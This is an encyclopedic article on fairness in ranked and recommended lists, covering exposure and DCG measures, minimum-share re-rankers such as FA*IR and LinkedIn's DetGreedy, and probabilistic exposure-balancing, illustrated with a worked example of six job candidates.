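# Fairness in top-K and personalised recommendation rankings: how it is defined, chosen, enforced and checked

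## How a top-K list shares out attention

Fairness in ranking is a field of computer science concerned with how software that ranks people, products or works should divide attention among them, and how evenly it should serve the people who read the result. Much of the field deals with recommender systems, the software that picks films on Netflix, songs on Spotify or vacancies on LinkedIn for each user. A recommender shows the user an ordered list of K items, called the top-K list. Each item has a provider, the seller, artist, publisher, employer or job candidate who gains when a user picks it. Users look mostly at the first few places, so the order affects who sells, who gets an interview and whose reporting people read. Since 2017 researchers have proposed many conflicting definitions of a fair list, but most start from the same few quantities.

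### From catalogue to list

A large platform's catalogue can hold hundreds of millions of items (Jeunen, Potapov and Ustimenko, 2023, *On (Normalised) Discounted Cumulative Gain as an Off-Policy Evaluation Metric*), too many for any system to score each time someone opens an app. A fast, light model therefore retrieves a set of candidates, and a slower model then scores each one for the user and sorts them. The app shows the first K. An item that the retrieval model misses gets no views, however well the second model would have scored it.

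The score estimates relevance, or how likely the item is to be what the user wants. It is often computed by collaborative filtering. *Fairness in Information Access Systems* (Ekstrand, Das and colleagues, 2022) describes a basic version that ignores the items' content and uses only records of who watched, bought or rated what. It finds people whose history resembles the user's and averages their ratings. *Fairness of Exposure in Rankings* (Singh and Joachims, 2018) uses the example of a hiring site, where an applicant with relevance 0.77 is one whom 77% of the employers making a given search would find relevant. The paper treats these numbers as known, but a working system has only a model's estimates of them.

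Sorting by relevance is the default because of a result from library search, the Probability Ranking Principle. Van Rijsbergen's textbook chapter *Probabilistic Retrieval* states roughly that if a system ranks documents by decreasing probability of relevance, and estimates those probabilities as well as its data allow, no other use of the same data will serve the user better. Suppose a list's value to the user is the sum of each item's relevance times a weight for its place, with weights that fall from top to bottom. If an item of relevance *a* stands above one of higher relevance *b*, swapping them raises the total by (*b* − *a*) times the difference between the two weights, which is positive. Any list out of order can therefore be improved, so the sorted list has the highest total.

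*The Probability Ranking Principle in IR* (Robertson, 1977) showed that the principle holds only under certain assumptions, and identified the main problem as judging each document separately from the rest. A second article on the same event may be highly relevant yet add little for someone who has read the first. The principle's guarantee also applies to a single request, not to the average over many, and covers only the user's interests. Items are placed by relevance, so a lead of 0.01 puts an item higher just as a lead of 0.5 does.

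### Position bias, exposure and DCG

Position bias is users' tendency to look more at higher places in a list, whatever items are there. Eye-tracking studies of web search found that gaze concentrates in the top left corner of the page and decreases further down. Researchers represent this by giving each place a weight, usually 1/log₂(1 + *j*) for place *j*. The weights for the first six places are 1, 0.631, 0.5, 0.431, 0.387 and 0.356.

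An item's exposure is the attention it can expect from the places it gets. Some systems draw the displayed order at random from several orderings, a method called stochastic ranking, so the general formula averages over places:

$$\text{Exposure}(i)=\sum_{j=1}^{K}P(i\text{ at place }j)\cdot\frac{1}{\log_2(1+j)}$$

For a fixed list this is just the weight of the item's place. Beyond place K the weight is zero.

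The same weights appear in the standard accuracy score for ranked lists, discounted cumulative gain or DCG. Järvelin and Kekäläinen (2002) set out the idea of discounting relevance that arrives late in the list. In its simplest form, with rel(*j*) for the relevance of the item at place *j*:

$$\text{DCG@}K=\sum_{j=1}^{K}\frac{\text{rel}(j)}{\log_2(1+j)}$$

Some versions of DCG put 2^rel − 1 in the numerator, and some use another base for the logarithm. Normalised DCG, or NDCG, divides a list's DCG by the highest DCG any order of the same items could reach, so a perfect order scores 1 and the base cancels out.

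Both scores make assumptions about how users behave. Jeunen and his co-authors showed which assumptions DCG needs to predict how many clicks (or likes, or sales) a new system would earn. Among other things, the chance that a user views an item must depend only on its position, a click must depend only on whether the user views the item and likes it, and neighbouring items must not influence each other. They also proved that normalising can reverse a comparison between systems. Take two users whose best possible DCGs are 2.0 and 0.5. One system scores 2.0 and 0.2 for them, and another scores 1.6 and 0.5. The first wins on total DCG, 2.2 to 2.1, but loses on average NDCG, 0.7 to 0.9, because normalising turns the second user's loss of 0.3 into a loss of 0.6. On the platform they tested, DCG followed the live results over time and NDCG did not. This matters for fairness research because much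 of it uses NDCG to measure how much ranking quality is lost when rankings are made fairer.

Position weights fit some screen layouts better than others. Kang, de Rijke and Oosterhuis (2026), in *Following the Eye-Tracking Evidence*, analysed gaze recordings of 87 people choosing films on 2,375 Netflix-like screens, each with ten swipeable rows. Attention fell from top to bottom, as the web-search pattern predicts, but the predicted decline from left to right did not hold once people swiped. The data were also evidence against the assumption that an item's position doesn't affect whether a user clicks on it after looking at it. Because each row listed its films in order of popularity, the effects of horizontal position and appeal are hard to separate. Even so, the logarithmic weight is a convention borrowed from single-column lists, so exposure figures based on it deserve less trust for a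 page of rows.

### Six candidates for one job

Singh and Joachims illustrate the trouble with a hiring site that ranks six applicants for a software engineering post, three men and three women. Their paper prints the relevances as 0.80 down to 0.75 in one place and 0.81 down to 0.76 in another. Neither set gives the DCG of 3.8193 that they report for the sorted list, while 0.82 down to 0.77 does. (They use natural logarithms; in base 2 the same list scores 2.647.) With those values, and letters for names:

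| Place | Candidate | Relevance | Exposure | Relevance × exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A (man) | 0.82 | 1.000 | 0.820 |
| 2 | B (man) | 0.81 | 0.631 | 0.511 |
| 3 | C (man) | 0.80 | 0.500 | 0.400 |
| 4 | D (woman) | 0.79 | 0.431 | 0.340 |
| 5 | E (woman) | 0.78 | 0.387 | 0.302 |
| 6 | F (woman) | 0.77 | 0.356 | 0.274 |

The men's average exposure is 0.710 and the women's is 0.391, which is 45% less, although the groups' average relevance differs by only 0.03. Singh and Joachims write "30% less", which is close to the absolute difference (0.32) but well below the relative difference.

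The order, meanwhile, makes almost no difference to employers. Ranking the three women above the three men would swap the two groups' exposure and lower NDCG by only about one per cent, from 1 to 0.989. Even the worst possible order, with F at the top and A at the bottom, scores 0.985. The argument for intervening is strongest in cases like this. Where relevance differs widely, moving people up the list reduces the ranking's usefulness to the user much more.

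### What a definition has to settle

A claim that this list is unfair must specify who is treated unfairly. *Multisided Fairness for Recommendation* (Burke, 2017) classifies recommender systems by whether fairness is at issue for the users, the providers of the items, or both. When a bank recommends its own credit cards, only the users can be treated unfairly, because the bank provides every card. On Kiva, members make interest-free loans to small entrepreneurs abroad. These lenders are in effect donors, so if Kiva recommended loans, the concern would be how the money is distributed among the entrepreneurs seeking it. A rental site can raise both concerns, since minority tenants should see homes like those shown to white tenants, and minority landlords should get applicants as well qualified as those other landlords get.

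Whether someone is a user or a provider depends on the product, so the same person can be either. Ekstrand and his co-authors note that a job seeker is the user of a vacancy recommender but the provider when a recruiter searches for candidates, as in the list of six. They add that some people are neither, such as the couriers who must deliver the restaurant meals an app recommends. The survey *Fairness in Recommender Systems* (2022) found that a large majority of papers consider either users or providers and few consider both.

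A definition must also specify whether it protects groups or individuals. Group fairness places a requirement on totals or averages, such as the mean exposure of women and of men. Individual fairness applies a requirement to each item or user, whatever its group. *Fairness in Rankings and Recommendations* (Pitoura, Stefanidis and Koutrika, 2021) adopts a classic version from work on classifiers, which requires that the difference in how a system treats two people be no larger than the difference between them. If that difference is measured by relevance, the sorted list fails this test at the very top, because A and B, both men, differ by 0.01 in relevance and by 0.369 in exposure.

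Fixing the group averages does not solve that problem. Suppose the site tosses a coin for each employer to decide whether to show the men or the women first. Both groups now have an average exposure of 0.551, but candidate A still gets 0.715 and C gets 0.428. Li, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Fairness in Recommendation*, call group and individual fairness orthogonal, meaning that neither guarantees the other. This is right as a general warning, but particular formulas can be linked. If every candidate's exposure is exactly proportional to relevance, then by simple addition each group's average exposure is proportional to its average relevance. Proportional group averages, however, do not guarantee that each candidate's exposure is proportional to relevance.

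A fairness rule can set a minimum (such as at least one woman among the first three), require equal exposure, or require exposure in proportion to relevance. For the six candidates, equal exposure means 0.551 for each group, and proportional exposure means about 0.561 for the men and 0.540 for the women, so the two standards nearly agree. They differ more when one group's relevance scores are much lower, and the choice between them then depends on where the scores came from. Singh and Joachims note in a footnote that the men's tiny advantage might come from 3% of employers being biased against women. A proportional rule would pass that bias on in full, though it wouldn't magnify it as sorting does. An equal split would cancel the bias but would also ignore any real difference in qualification.

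### Why definitions for yes/no decisions do not carry over

Research on algorithmic fairness first focused on classifiers, programs that make a yes-or-no decision about one person at a time, such as whether to grant a loan. Its simplest test, statistical parity, compares the rate of favourable decisions between groups. Under a rule of thumb in American employment law, a selection rate below four-fifths of the other group's is a warning sign of discrimination.

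For the six candidates, the favourable answer in that test would be "shown to the employer". If the screen holds six names, both groups have a rate of 100% and the list passes. If it holds three, the rate is 100% for the men and zero for the women, so the list fails by the largest possible margin, even though the order hasn't changed. Neither result reflects the 45% gap, because a yes/no test cannot account for first place being worth more than sixth.

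Places in a ranking are also scarce, whereas a classifier can, at least in principle, give every item a favourable answer. The crucial difference, according to *Fairness in Ranking* (Zehlike, Yang and Stoyanovich, 2022), is that a classifier labels each item independently, while a ranking positions items relative to one another, so one can move up only if another moves down. Tests based on error rates are also harder to apply to rankings, because they compare each decision with a true outcome. A borrower repays or defaults no matter which bank employee handled the file, but relevance has no such fixed value, since one employer may want an applicant another would pass over.

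A loan applicant typically gets one decision, but a recommender produces many lists, and a candidate ranked sixth for one employer can be ranked first for the next. Ekstrand and colleagues observe that this repetition lets a system be fair on average over many lists even though no single list could be. Someone who checks only one list may therefore learn very little about whether the system is fair.

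### Fairness and diversity

Fairness overlaps with diversity, which recommender researchers had studied for years before 2017. A list with more women on it looks more diverse, and some of the same techniques serve both goals. Singh and Joachims argue that the purposes differ. Diversification serves the user, who may be bored by ten similar films or may have typed an ambiguous query, whereas provider fairness gives the items their own claim, which can hold even when the user gains nothing from it.

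Diverse lists can still be unfair to the people whose items are ranked. Maximal marginal relevance, a common method for diversifying lists, marks an item down for resembling those already placed above it. On a news site, the second-best report of a story then loses its place to a report on something else, even if it is as useful as the first. Readers get variety, but the second reporter loses attention. Burke points out that a platform can also make every list diverse by recommending the same few "diverse" items to everyone. A music service that put one song by a woman in every top ten, always by the same singer, would pass any check of its individual lists while never recommending the other women in its catalogue.

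## Requiring a minimum share of places in the list

One way to make a list fairer is to reserve places for a group, for example by requiring at least two women among the first five names. The group is usually called the protected group, because a law or company policy names it. Such a rule must specify a target share, *p*, and where in the list to count.

Counting over the whole top-K list ignores the order within it. The survey by Zehlike and colleagues describes a university that has eight applicants, four of them women, and will interview four. The four highest scorers are three men and one woman, who is in third place. Replacing the fourth-placed man with the next-highest-scoring woman gives two of each, but both women are now at the bottom of the list. If the university interviews in list order and may stop early, the share has to hold in every prefix (the first place, the first two,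 the first three and so on), which moves a woman up to second place.

### Comparing shares at successive cut-offs

Yang and Stoyanovich (2016), in *Measuring Fairness in Ranked Outputs*, compared the protected group's share of the first 10, 20, 30 places and so on with its share of everyone ranked. If *s*ᵢ is the number of protected candidates in the first *i* places and *N* is the length of the full ranking, their simplest measure is:

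$$\text{rND}=\frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i}\frac{\left|\,s_i/i-s_N/N\,\right|}{\log_2 i},\qquad i=10,\,20,\,30,\,\dots,\,N$$

The logarithm gives early cut-offs more weight, as in DCG. Dividing by *Z*, the largest value the sum can take, keeps scores between 0 (even) and 1. The first check comes at place 10, so five women in places 6 to 10 score the same as five women in places 1 to 5. This is a serious weakness for a list that people read on a phone.

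A second version, rKL, replaces the simple difference with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two sets of proportions are. It handles more than two groups and is smoother, which helps if a program has to optimise it. The two measures can differ on how much fairer one ranking is than another. Yang and Stoyanovich ranked nearly 7,000 American criminal defendants, with black defendants as the protected group. Ranking by number of prior arrests instead of a commercial reoffending score cut rND by about half, from 0.44 to 0.23, but cut rKL by about three quarters, from 0.17 to 0.04. Neither measure has a threshold at which a list becomes unfair.

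Their paper also gives a method for generating test data, which later work adopted. The method builds a list by tossing a weighted coin for each place. If the coin lands heads, which happens with probability *p*, the place goes to the best remaining protected candidate. Otherwise, it goes to the best remaining unprotected candidate.

### Limits at every place

*Ranking with Fairness Constraints* (Celis, Straszak and Vishnoi, 2017) turned the comparison into a hard limit. The algorithm takes as input a minimum and maximum number of items from each group for every prefix of the list. It then looks for the most valuable list, by DCG or a similar score, that meets all these limits. With two groups, a maximum for one sets a minimum for the other, since at most two men in the first four places means at least two women.

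How hard this is to compute depends on whether groups overlap. If every item belongs to exactly one group, the best list can be found efficiently, and with caps alone a single greedy pass is enough. If items can have three or more attributes, such as gender, ethnicity and age group, even deciding whether any list satisfies the caps is NP-hard, meaning that no known method solves every large case in reasonable time. For these cases, Celis and colleagues offer a fast approximation that requires a plentiful supply of suitable items. With three attributes per item, it guarantees only a fifth of the best possible value and may let a group reach twice its cap. They expect it to do much better on real data, where valuable items with many attributes are rare.

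They left the choice of limits to the user. The next two systems each derive limits from a single target share.

### FA\*IR: a statistical test at every prefix

Zehlike, Hajian and colleagues (2017), in *FA\*IR*, ask whether a list could plausibly have come from the weighted coin. Suppose the first *i* places hold *x* protected candidates. The chance of getting *x* or fewer by tossing a coin with probability *p* is the cumulative binomial probability:

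$$F(x;i,p)=\sum_{j=0}^{x}\binom{i}{j}p^{j}(1-p)^{i-j}$$

The prefix passes if this chance is above a chosen significance level α, and the list passes if every prefix does. If *p* = 0.4 and α = 0.1, the chance of no protected candidate in the first four places is 0.6⁴, or about 0.13, so the list may still have none. For the first five places it is 0.078, so the list must have at least one. The same calculation gives a minimum of two in the first nine places and three in the first twelve. Storing these minimums in a table makes checking a list very quick.

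Zehlike and colleagues illustrate the test with lists from XING, a job site used mostly in German-speaking countries. The list for "copywriter" has six men before the first woman, so it fails at place 5. The list for "economist" has a woman first and then nine men, so it passes at place 5 but fails at place 9. In the list for "market research analyst", men are the minority and hold two of the first ten places. This passes at *p* = 0.4 but fails at *p* = 0.5, which requires three men.

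These verdicts come from testing every prefix at α = 0.1, which is slightly too strict because each extra test is another chance to fail by bad luck. With *p* = 0.5 and ten places, a list built by fair coin tosses fails at least one test 12.9% of the time instead of the intended 10%. The usual correction for multiple tests is unsuitable because it assumes the tests are independent, and neighbouring prefixes share most of their candidates. Zehlike and colleagues calculate the exact failure rate, working from one increase in the required minimum to the next, and search for the per-prefix level that brings the overall rate to 10%. For *p* = 0.5, that level is 0.031 for a list of 40 and 0.0096 for a list of 1,000.

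There may be no such level for short lists or low targets, because counts are whole numbers and the failure rate therefore moves in jumps. With six places and *p* = 0.5, it goes from 6.25% to 12.5% with no value in between. Zehlike and colleagues report no valid level for 40 places when *p* is 0.4 or less, or for 100 places when *p* is 0.2 or less, and four of their ten experimental settings fall in those ranges. The test suits long rankings better than the lists of ten or twenty items that recommenders usually show.

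The re-ranking step is simple:

1. Sort the protected candidates into one queue by score, and everyone else into another.
2. At each place, look up the minimum number of protected candidates required so far.
3. If the list would fall short, take the best remaining protected candidate. Otherwise take the better of the two candidates at the front of the queues.

The method keeps the original order within each group, so only people outside the protected group can be ranked below someone with a lower score. Zehlike and colleagues proved that the method leaves out as little merit as the minimums allow, measured by the person it treats worst. If either group has fewer than *K* candidates, the guarantee does not hold, and the end of the list may miss its minimum.

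### What the re-ranking cost

The experiments covered criminal-risk scores (COMPAS, with the people least likely to reoffend ranked first, as they might be for a pardon), German credit ratings, American SAT results and the XING profiles. In the four runs below, re-ranking noticeably raised the protected group's share. Re-ranking can also place someone above a person with a higher score. The last column gives the number of places lost by the person for whom that difference in scores was largest.

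| Data and protected group | *p* | Share before | Share after | NDCG | Places lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS, African Americans | 0.5 | 25% | 46% | 0.9858 | 319 |
| German credit, under 35 | 0.6 | 24% | 50% | 0.9913 | 30 |
| German credit, under 25 | 0.2 | 9% | 15% | 0.9983 | 7 |
| SAT, women | 0.6 | 49% | 57% | 0.9996 | 365 |

All four lists end up below their target, because the test only rejects shortfalls too large to put down to chance. Someone who needs 50% has to set *p* higher than 0.5.

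NDCG hardly changes, yet in the COMPAS run one person dropped 319 places in a list of 1,000. An average dominated by the top of the list can hide such a loss, so Zehlike and colleagues also report the worst case. The number of places lost can also exaggerate the harm when many people have nearly the same score. The SAT applicant who dropped 365 places was overtaken by someone who scored only 0.0167 lower on a scale from 0 to 1.

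For comparison, they ran a method by Michael Feldman and colleagues that gives each protected candidate the score of the equally placed person in the other group. FA\*IR usually reduced ranking quality less. On the COMPAS data, the older method gave protected candidates 51% of the places, but its NDCG was 0.9779 and its largest drop for any one person was 393 places. It did better on the SAT data, where the largest drop was 241 places.

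The XING experiments reveal very little, because FA\*IR never repaired the lists that motivated it. Zehlike and colleagues did not have the site's scores, so they made their own by multiplying months of work and education by profile views. Under that score, all three lists already had enough people of the protected gender to pass the test, so FA\*IR changed nothing.

### LinkedIn's floor and ceiling

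LinkedIn Talent Search lets recruiters look for candidates by skill, title and place. In 2018 the company added a re-ranker, described by Geyik, Ambler and Kenthapadi (2019), in *Fairness-Aware Ranking in Search & Recommendation Systems*, which dispenses with statistical tests. For every group with target share *p*, and every prefix of *k* places, the group's count must satisfy:

$$\lfloor p\,k\rfloor\;\le\;\text{count}_k\;\le\;\lceil p\,k\rceil$$

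The brackets round down on the left and up on the right, so a group's count must differ from its exact share by less than one person. The algorithm they deployed, DetGreedy, fills one place at a time. If any groups are about to fall below their minimum, it takes the highest-scoring candidate from those groups. Otherwise, it takes the highest-scoring candidate whose group has not reached its maximum.

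DetGreedy can fail to meet the minimums when there are four or more groups. Suppose the targets are 40%, 40%, 10% and 10%, and the two small groups have the top scorers. Their candidates take the first two places. By place 3, each large group must have a candidate, but only one place is left. Geyik and colleagues proved that this cannot happen with three groups or fewer, and they designed a slower algorithm, DetConstSort, that always meets the minimums. In simulations with two to ten groups, DetGreedy missed more minimums as groups were added but kept the highest NDCG of the fair methods. LinkedIn was balancing only gender, so it chose the simpler DetGreedy.

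Two measures track the result. Skew is the natural logarithm of a group's share of the first *k* places divided by its target, so zero is on target and negative values mean too few. If men make up 40% of the qualified pool and 20 of the top 100, skew is ln(0.20/0.40) = ln 0.5, or −0.69. (The paper prints −0.3, which is the base-10 logarithm.) MinSkew is the value for the worst-off group. The other measure, NDKL, is close to Yang and Stoyanovich's rKL but checks every prefix instead of every tenth:

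$$\text{NDKL}=\frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i=1}^{K}\frac{d_i}{\log_2(i+1)},\qquad Z=\sum_{i=1}^{K}\frac{1}{\log_2(i+1)}$$

Here *d*ᵢ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the group shares in the first *i* places and the targets. NDKL summarises a whole list in one number, but that number does not show whether men or women are short of places.

Geyik and colleagues corrected finished lists instead of retraining the model because a separate component works with any model and can run after the site's other rules, such as removing candidates who already work at the recruiter's company. They also preferred a plain proportion to a significance test because it is easier to explain. A recruiter who knows the gender mix of a talent pool sees the same mix in the results.

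### The live test, and what LinkedIn did next

For three weeks in 2018, LinkedIn ran an A/B test on hundreds of thousands of recruiters. A randomly chosen half saw candidates in score order, and the other half saw DetGreedy's lists. DetGreedy raised the share of searches that met the floors from 33% to 95%. Average MinSkew over the first 100 places rose from −0.259 to −0.011, meaning the worse-off gender went from about 77% of its target share to about 99%. The number of messages recruiters sent and the number candidates accepted changed by no more than about 1%, and neither change was statistically significant. LinkedIn then switched every recruiter to the new lists.

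This is strong evidence that the rule did not disrupt the business, but weaker evidence that it helped candidates. The fairness figures measure what the algorithm already enforces, and the message counts are totals, so they do not show whether recruiters contacted more women.

It is unclear whether the re-ranker still runs. MIT Technology Review (2021) described it as in use and said that the rival job site Monster did not correct for bias in the same way. *Corporate America is still too male* (Thier, 2022) reported that LinkedIn introduced "Diversity Nudges" in 2022. These notices alert recruiters when a talent pool is unbalanced by gender and leave the response to them. *Disentangling and Operationalizing AI Fairness at LinkedIn* (Jain, Wu and colleagues, 2023) set out a company framework that separates equal treatment by the AI from a wider strategy for equitable products. Under that division,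 a quota in the ranking model's output no longer looks like the default remedy.

The best outside evidence comes from Behzad, Devic and colleagues (2025), in *An External Fairness Evaluation of LinkedIn Talent Search*. They collected results for 78 queries, covering about 26,000 candidates, between December 2024 and May 2025. They worked without LinkedIn's knowledge, through the cheaper Recruiter Lite product, and inferred gender mainly from first names, a method that matched manual labels 95% of the time. In queries where they could see nearly the whole pool, women were almost always under-represented in the first 25 places, which make up the first page of results. The gap was widest on that page and close to zero after about place 75.

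Among the 12 queries with the most complete data, skew for women went as low as about −1.5, meaning their share of the list was 22% of the target. If a list meets LinkedIn's floor, skew stays above −0.69 once the list includes a woman, because rounding down removes less than half of any number that is at least 1. Before the first woman appears, the logarithm is undefined and the plotted value depends on how the analyst handles zero. The finding is hard to reconcile with a working DetGreedy, but it isn't proof, because some profiles were hidden, some inferred genders were wrong, and the full Recruiter product may behave differently.

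A more recent LinkedIn paper, *Productionized Fairness Measurement Under Privacy Constraints* (Osoba, He and colleagues, 2026), describes a system now in use that tests the company's rankings for racial disparities without storing anyone's estimated race. The system reports disparities but does not reorder lists.

### The six candidates under both rules

The list of three men followed by three women, with *p* = 0.5, separates the two rules clearly.

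| Place | Sorted list | Women so far | FA\*IR minimum (α = 0.1) | LinkedIn floor | DetGreedy's list |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A (man) | 0 | 0 | 0 | A (man) |
| 2 | B (man) | 0 | 0 | 1 | D (woman) |
| 3 | C (man) | 0 | 0 | 1 | B (man) |
| 4 | D (woman) | 1 | 1 | 2 | E (woman) |
| 5 | E (woman) | 2 | 1 | 2 | C (man) |
| 6 | F (woman) | 3 | 1 | 3 | F (woman) |

FA\*IR passes the sorted list and would return it unchanged, because a fair coin has a 12.5% chance of landing tails three times in a row, just above the 10% level. A list of only the first three names, all men, would pass too, so an employer whose screen shows three names would see no women. The coin test is lenient because it treats the supply of both groups as endless. Shuffling these six people at random would put the three men first only 5% of the time, which a test at the 10% level would reject.

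The list breaks LinkedIn's rule at places 2, 3 and 4. DetGreedy's alternating order lowers DCG from 2.647 to 2.643, a loss of 0.16%. The women's average exposure rises from 0.391 to 0.473 and the men's falls from 0.710 to 0.629, so the women still get 25% less, compared with 45% before. The new list meets every floor and ceiling, but the man comes first in each pair of places. Removing the remaining exposure gap is possible with a limit on exposure itself, but not with a rule that only counts men and women.

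NDKL falls from 0.466 to 0.221. No order of these six people scores lower, because whoever comes first gives one gender 100% of the first prefix. That first place accounts for 95% of the remaining score. Because a short list may be unable to reach zero, it makes sense to compare its score with the lowest it could reach.

### Who chooses the target

Neither algorithm can determine whether a group's low placing is unjust. In the FA\*IR paper, Zehlike and colleagues expect the user to know this already and to take *p* from a law or a voluntary commitment. Their examples are the American federal government's goal that people with disabilities make up 12% of its agencies' workers, and Spain's rule that women make up at least 40% of candidates in larger voting districts.

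LinkedIn calculates *p* separately for each search, as each gender's share of the members who match the recruiter's criteria. Geyik and colleagues relate this to equality of opportunity, in the sense that a qualified man and a qualified woman are equally likely to reach the top results. Using each gender's share of all members would instead give demographic parity, which ignores qualifications. The weakness of LinkedIn's choice is that the search criteria may not measure qualification equally well for men and women. MIT Technology Review reported that men list more skills than women do, at lower levels of proficiency. If a search matches on listed skills, the pool already favours men, and the re-ranker preserves that imbalance.

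Fixed shares also take no account of how far apart the candidates are. Suppose the three women's relevances were 0.40, 0.39 and 0.38. DetGreedy would produce the same alternating list, but the loss of DCG would be 4.5% instead of 0.16%. Supporters of minimum shares reply that the scores may be part of the problem. Zehlike and colleagues give the example of ranking pilots by hours flown: if airlines gave black pilots fewer chances to fly, the hours record that treatment along with skill. A minimum share limits the damage without anyone having to estimate its size. It is a good reply where there is independent evidence of bias in the scores, and a poor one where there is none. (Whether the law allows such targets is a separate matter, which depends on the setting.)

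Neither rule guarantees small groups much near the top of the list. With *p* = 0.1, LinkedIn's floor first requires a protected candidate by place 10, and FA\*IR's uncorrected test only by place 22. If a group has two people in a pool of 100, LinkedIn's floor guarantees them nothing before place 50. LinkedIn takes its target from the pool, so the pool always contains enough candidates to meet it. A target set from outside can require more candidates from a group than the pool contains, and Geyik and colleagues suggest falling back on the next-best group when one runs out.

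### Overlapping groups and combined rankings

Candidates have a gender, an age and an ethnicity at once. LinkedIn's framework handles this by treating each combination as its own group, so three genders and three age bands make nine groups. But if the nine groups are equal, no group's minimum takes effect before place 9.

A list can meet separate targets for women and for black candidates without including any black women. *Generalizing Fair Top-k Selection* (Cai, 2026) lets groups overlap and lets the user add a target for any combination. The method adjusts the scoring formula for everyone instead of moving people after scoring, which can amount to using different criteria for different groups and which Cai regards as a legal risk. In Cai's example, a college weights school grades and SAT scores equally and admits 500 students, including 150 women and 30 black students, but wants at least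 200 women and 50 black students. The algorithm looks for the smallest change in the weights that meets both targets, such as 60% for grades and 40% for the SAT.

Sometimes no acceptable weights exist, and the college must rethink the formula or the targets. Ties also matter, because which of several equally scored applicants gets the last place can decide whether a target is met. Cai proved that, with ties taken into account, the problem is NP-hard when there are many groups, even if the formula has just two ingredients, though it stays manageable for short lists and few groups. His targets govern only which applicants are selected, not their order.

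Often several interviewers have each ranked the candidates, so there is no single score to adjust. In *Fairness in Aggregation*, Chakraborty, Mazumdar and colleagues (2026) combine such rankings into one top-*k* list with a minimum and maximum share of places for each group. They look for the list with the smallest total disagreement with the interviewers' rankings. The disagreement between two rankings is the sum of the number of places each candidate moves. For example, between the sorted list of six and DetGreedy's list, B and E each move one place and C and D each move two, so the disagreement is 6.

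Earlier methods found the fair ranking closest to each interviewer's and picked the best of those, which guaranteed a total at most three times the optimum. Chakraborty and colleagues gave the first efficient algorithm that finds the optimal fair top-*k* list. They write the task as a linear program, a type of optimisation that normally allows fractional answers, such as half a candidate in a place. Rounding the fractions could break the group limits, but they proved that the program always has an optimal solution in whole numbers, so no rounding is needed. For a full ranking of all candidates, they guarantee a total at most twice the optimum. The method requires groups that do not overlap, and it enforces the limits only over the first *k* places as a whole, so a list of ten can meet them with every protected candidate in the bottom half.

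## Dividing exposure between groups of items

LinkedIn's rule left the women in the list of six with 25% less exposure than the men, and no fixed order can give the two groups equal exposure. The gender in first place gets at least 12% more, even if its other two members come last. Singh and Joachims avoided this problem by showing different employers different lists and calculating how often each should appear.

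### Choosing probabilities instead of an order

Six candidates can be ranked in 720 orders, and for 25 candidates the number of orders has 26 digits, which is too many to search. But exposure and DCG depend only on how often each item lands in each position. Singh and Joachims therefore work with a table *P*, in which *P*ᵢⱼ is the probability that item *i* is ranked at position *j*. For six candidates, the table has 36 entries. Each row adds up to 1 because every item has a position, and each column adds up to 1 because every position holds one item, which makes the table doubly stochastic.

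Let *u* be the column of relevances and *v* the column of place weights. The expected value of the list to the user is then

$$U(P)=\sum_{i}\sum_{j}u_i\,P_{ij}\,v_j=u^{\top}Pv$$

With logarithmic weights this is the expected DCG. The task is to find the table that solves

$$\max_P\;u^{\top}Pv\quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_i P_{ij}=1,\;\;\sum_j P_{ij}=1,\;\;0\le P_{ij}\le 1,\;\;f^{\top}Pg=h$$

The last condition is the fairness rule. The column *f* has a number for each item, usually marking its group, *g* has a number for each place, and *h* is the target. Every line uses only sums of the entries of *P* multiplied by fixed numbers, so this is a linear program, which standard software solves exactly and quickly. Fractional entries are acceptable here because they are probabilities, unlike in Chakraborty and colleagues' program. Without the fairness rule, the solution is the sorted list.

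An app cannot display a table of probabilities, so the next step turns it back into lists. A theorem named after Garrett Birkhoff and John von Neumann guarantees that every doubly stochastic table is a weighted average of ordinary orders. One way to find them is as follows:

1. Pick an order in which every item stands at a place where its probability is above zero.
2. Give that order a weight equal to the smallest of those probabilities, and subtract this weight from each of them.
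3. Repeat until nothing is left.

Each round reduces at least one entry to zero, so the procedure ends. A split into at most (*N* − 1)² + 1 orders always exists, which is 26 for six candidates, but in practice a simple rule may need only two or three. For each user, the site draws one of these orders with probability equal to its weight.

### Three rules for the split

Write Exposure(*G*) for the average exposure of the items in group *G*, and U(*G*) for their average relevance. Singh and Joachims work out three rules. Equal exposure requires

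$$\text{Exposure}(G_0)=\text{Exposure}(G_1)$$

Exposure proportional to relevance requires

$$\frac{\text{Exposure}(G_0)}{U(G_0)}=\frac{\text{Exposure}(G_1)}{U(G_1)}$$

Their third rule concerns clicks. It assumes that a user clicks on an item if they look at it and find it relevant, so an item's expected clicks are its exposure times its relevance. If CTR(*G*) is the average of these over the group, the rule is

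$$\frac{\text{CTR}(G_0)}{U(G_0)}=\frac{\text{CTR}(G_1)}{U(G_1)},\qquad \text{CTR}(G)=\frac{1}{|G|}\sum_{i\in G}u_i\cdot\text{Exposure}(i)$$

All three rules can be written as *f*ᵀ*Pg* = *h*, with *g* = *v* and *h* = 0. For equal exposure, *f* is 1/|*G*₀| for members of one group and −1/|*G*₁| for members of the other. The proportional rule divides each of these values by the average relevance of the item's group. The click rule does the same, then multiplies the result by the item's own relevance. With more groups or more attributes, the program has an extra condition for each pair of groups.

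### The six candidates by hand

With natural logarithms, the weights for the six places are 1.443, 0.910, 0.721, 0.621, 0.558 and 0.514. The sorted list has a DCG of 3.8193. Per unit of relevance, the men in the list get 1.7483 times the women's exposure, a ratio that Singh and Joachims also report.

The best solution with equal exposure is an even mix of two lists:

- A, D, E, B, F, C
- D, A, B, E, C, F

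In the list that starts with A, the men are at places 1, 4 and 6, whose weights add up to 2.578, and the women are at places 2, 3 and 5, whose weights add up to 2.190. The other list swaps the two groups' places, so each group's total averages 2.384 across the two lists. The lists have DCGs of 3.8089 and 3.7972, so the expected DCG is 3.8031, and employers lose 0.4% of the list's value.

For proportional exposure, the men should get 0.81/0.78 = 1.038 times as much exposure as the women, which is 2.429 of the total of 4.768. If the site shows the list headed by A with probability *q*, the men get 2.190 + 0.388*q* on average, so *q* must be about 0.62. The expected DCG is then 3.8044.

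| Rule | A's list : D's list | Men's exposure ÷ women's | Expected DCG |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (sorted list) | – | 1.82 | 3.8193 |
| Equal exposure | 50 : 50 | 1.00 | 3.8031 |
| Exposure proportional to relevance | 62 : 38 | 1.04 | 3.8044 |
| Clicks proportional to relevance | almost exactly 50 : 50 | 1.00 | 3.8031 |

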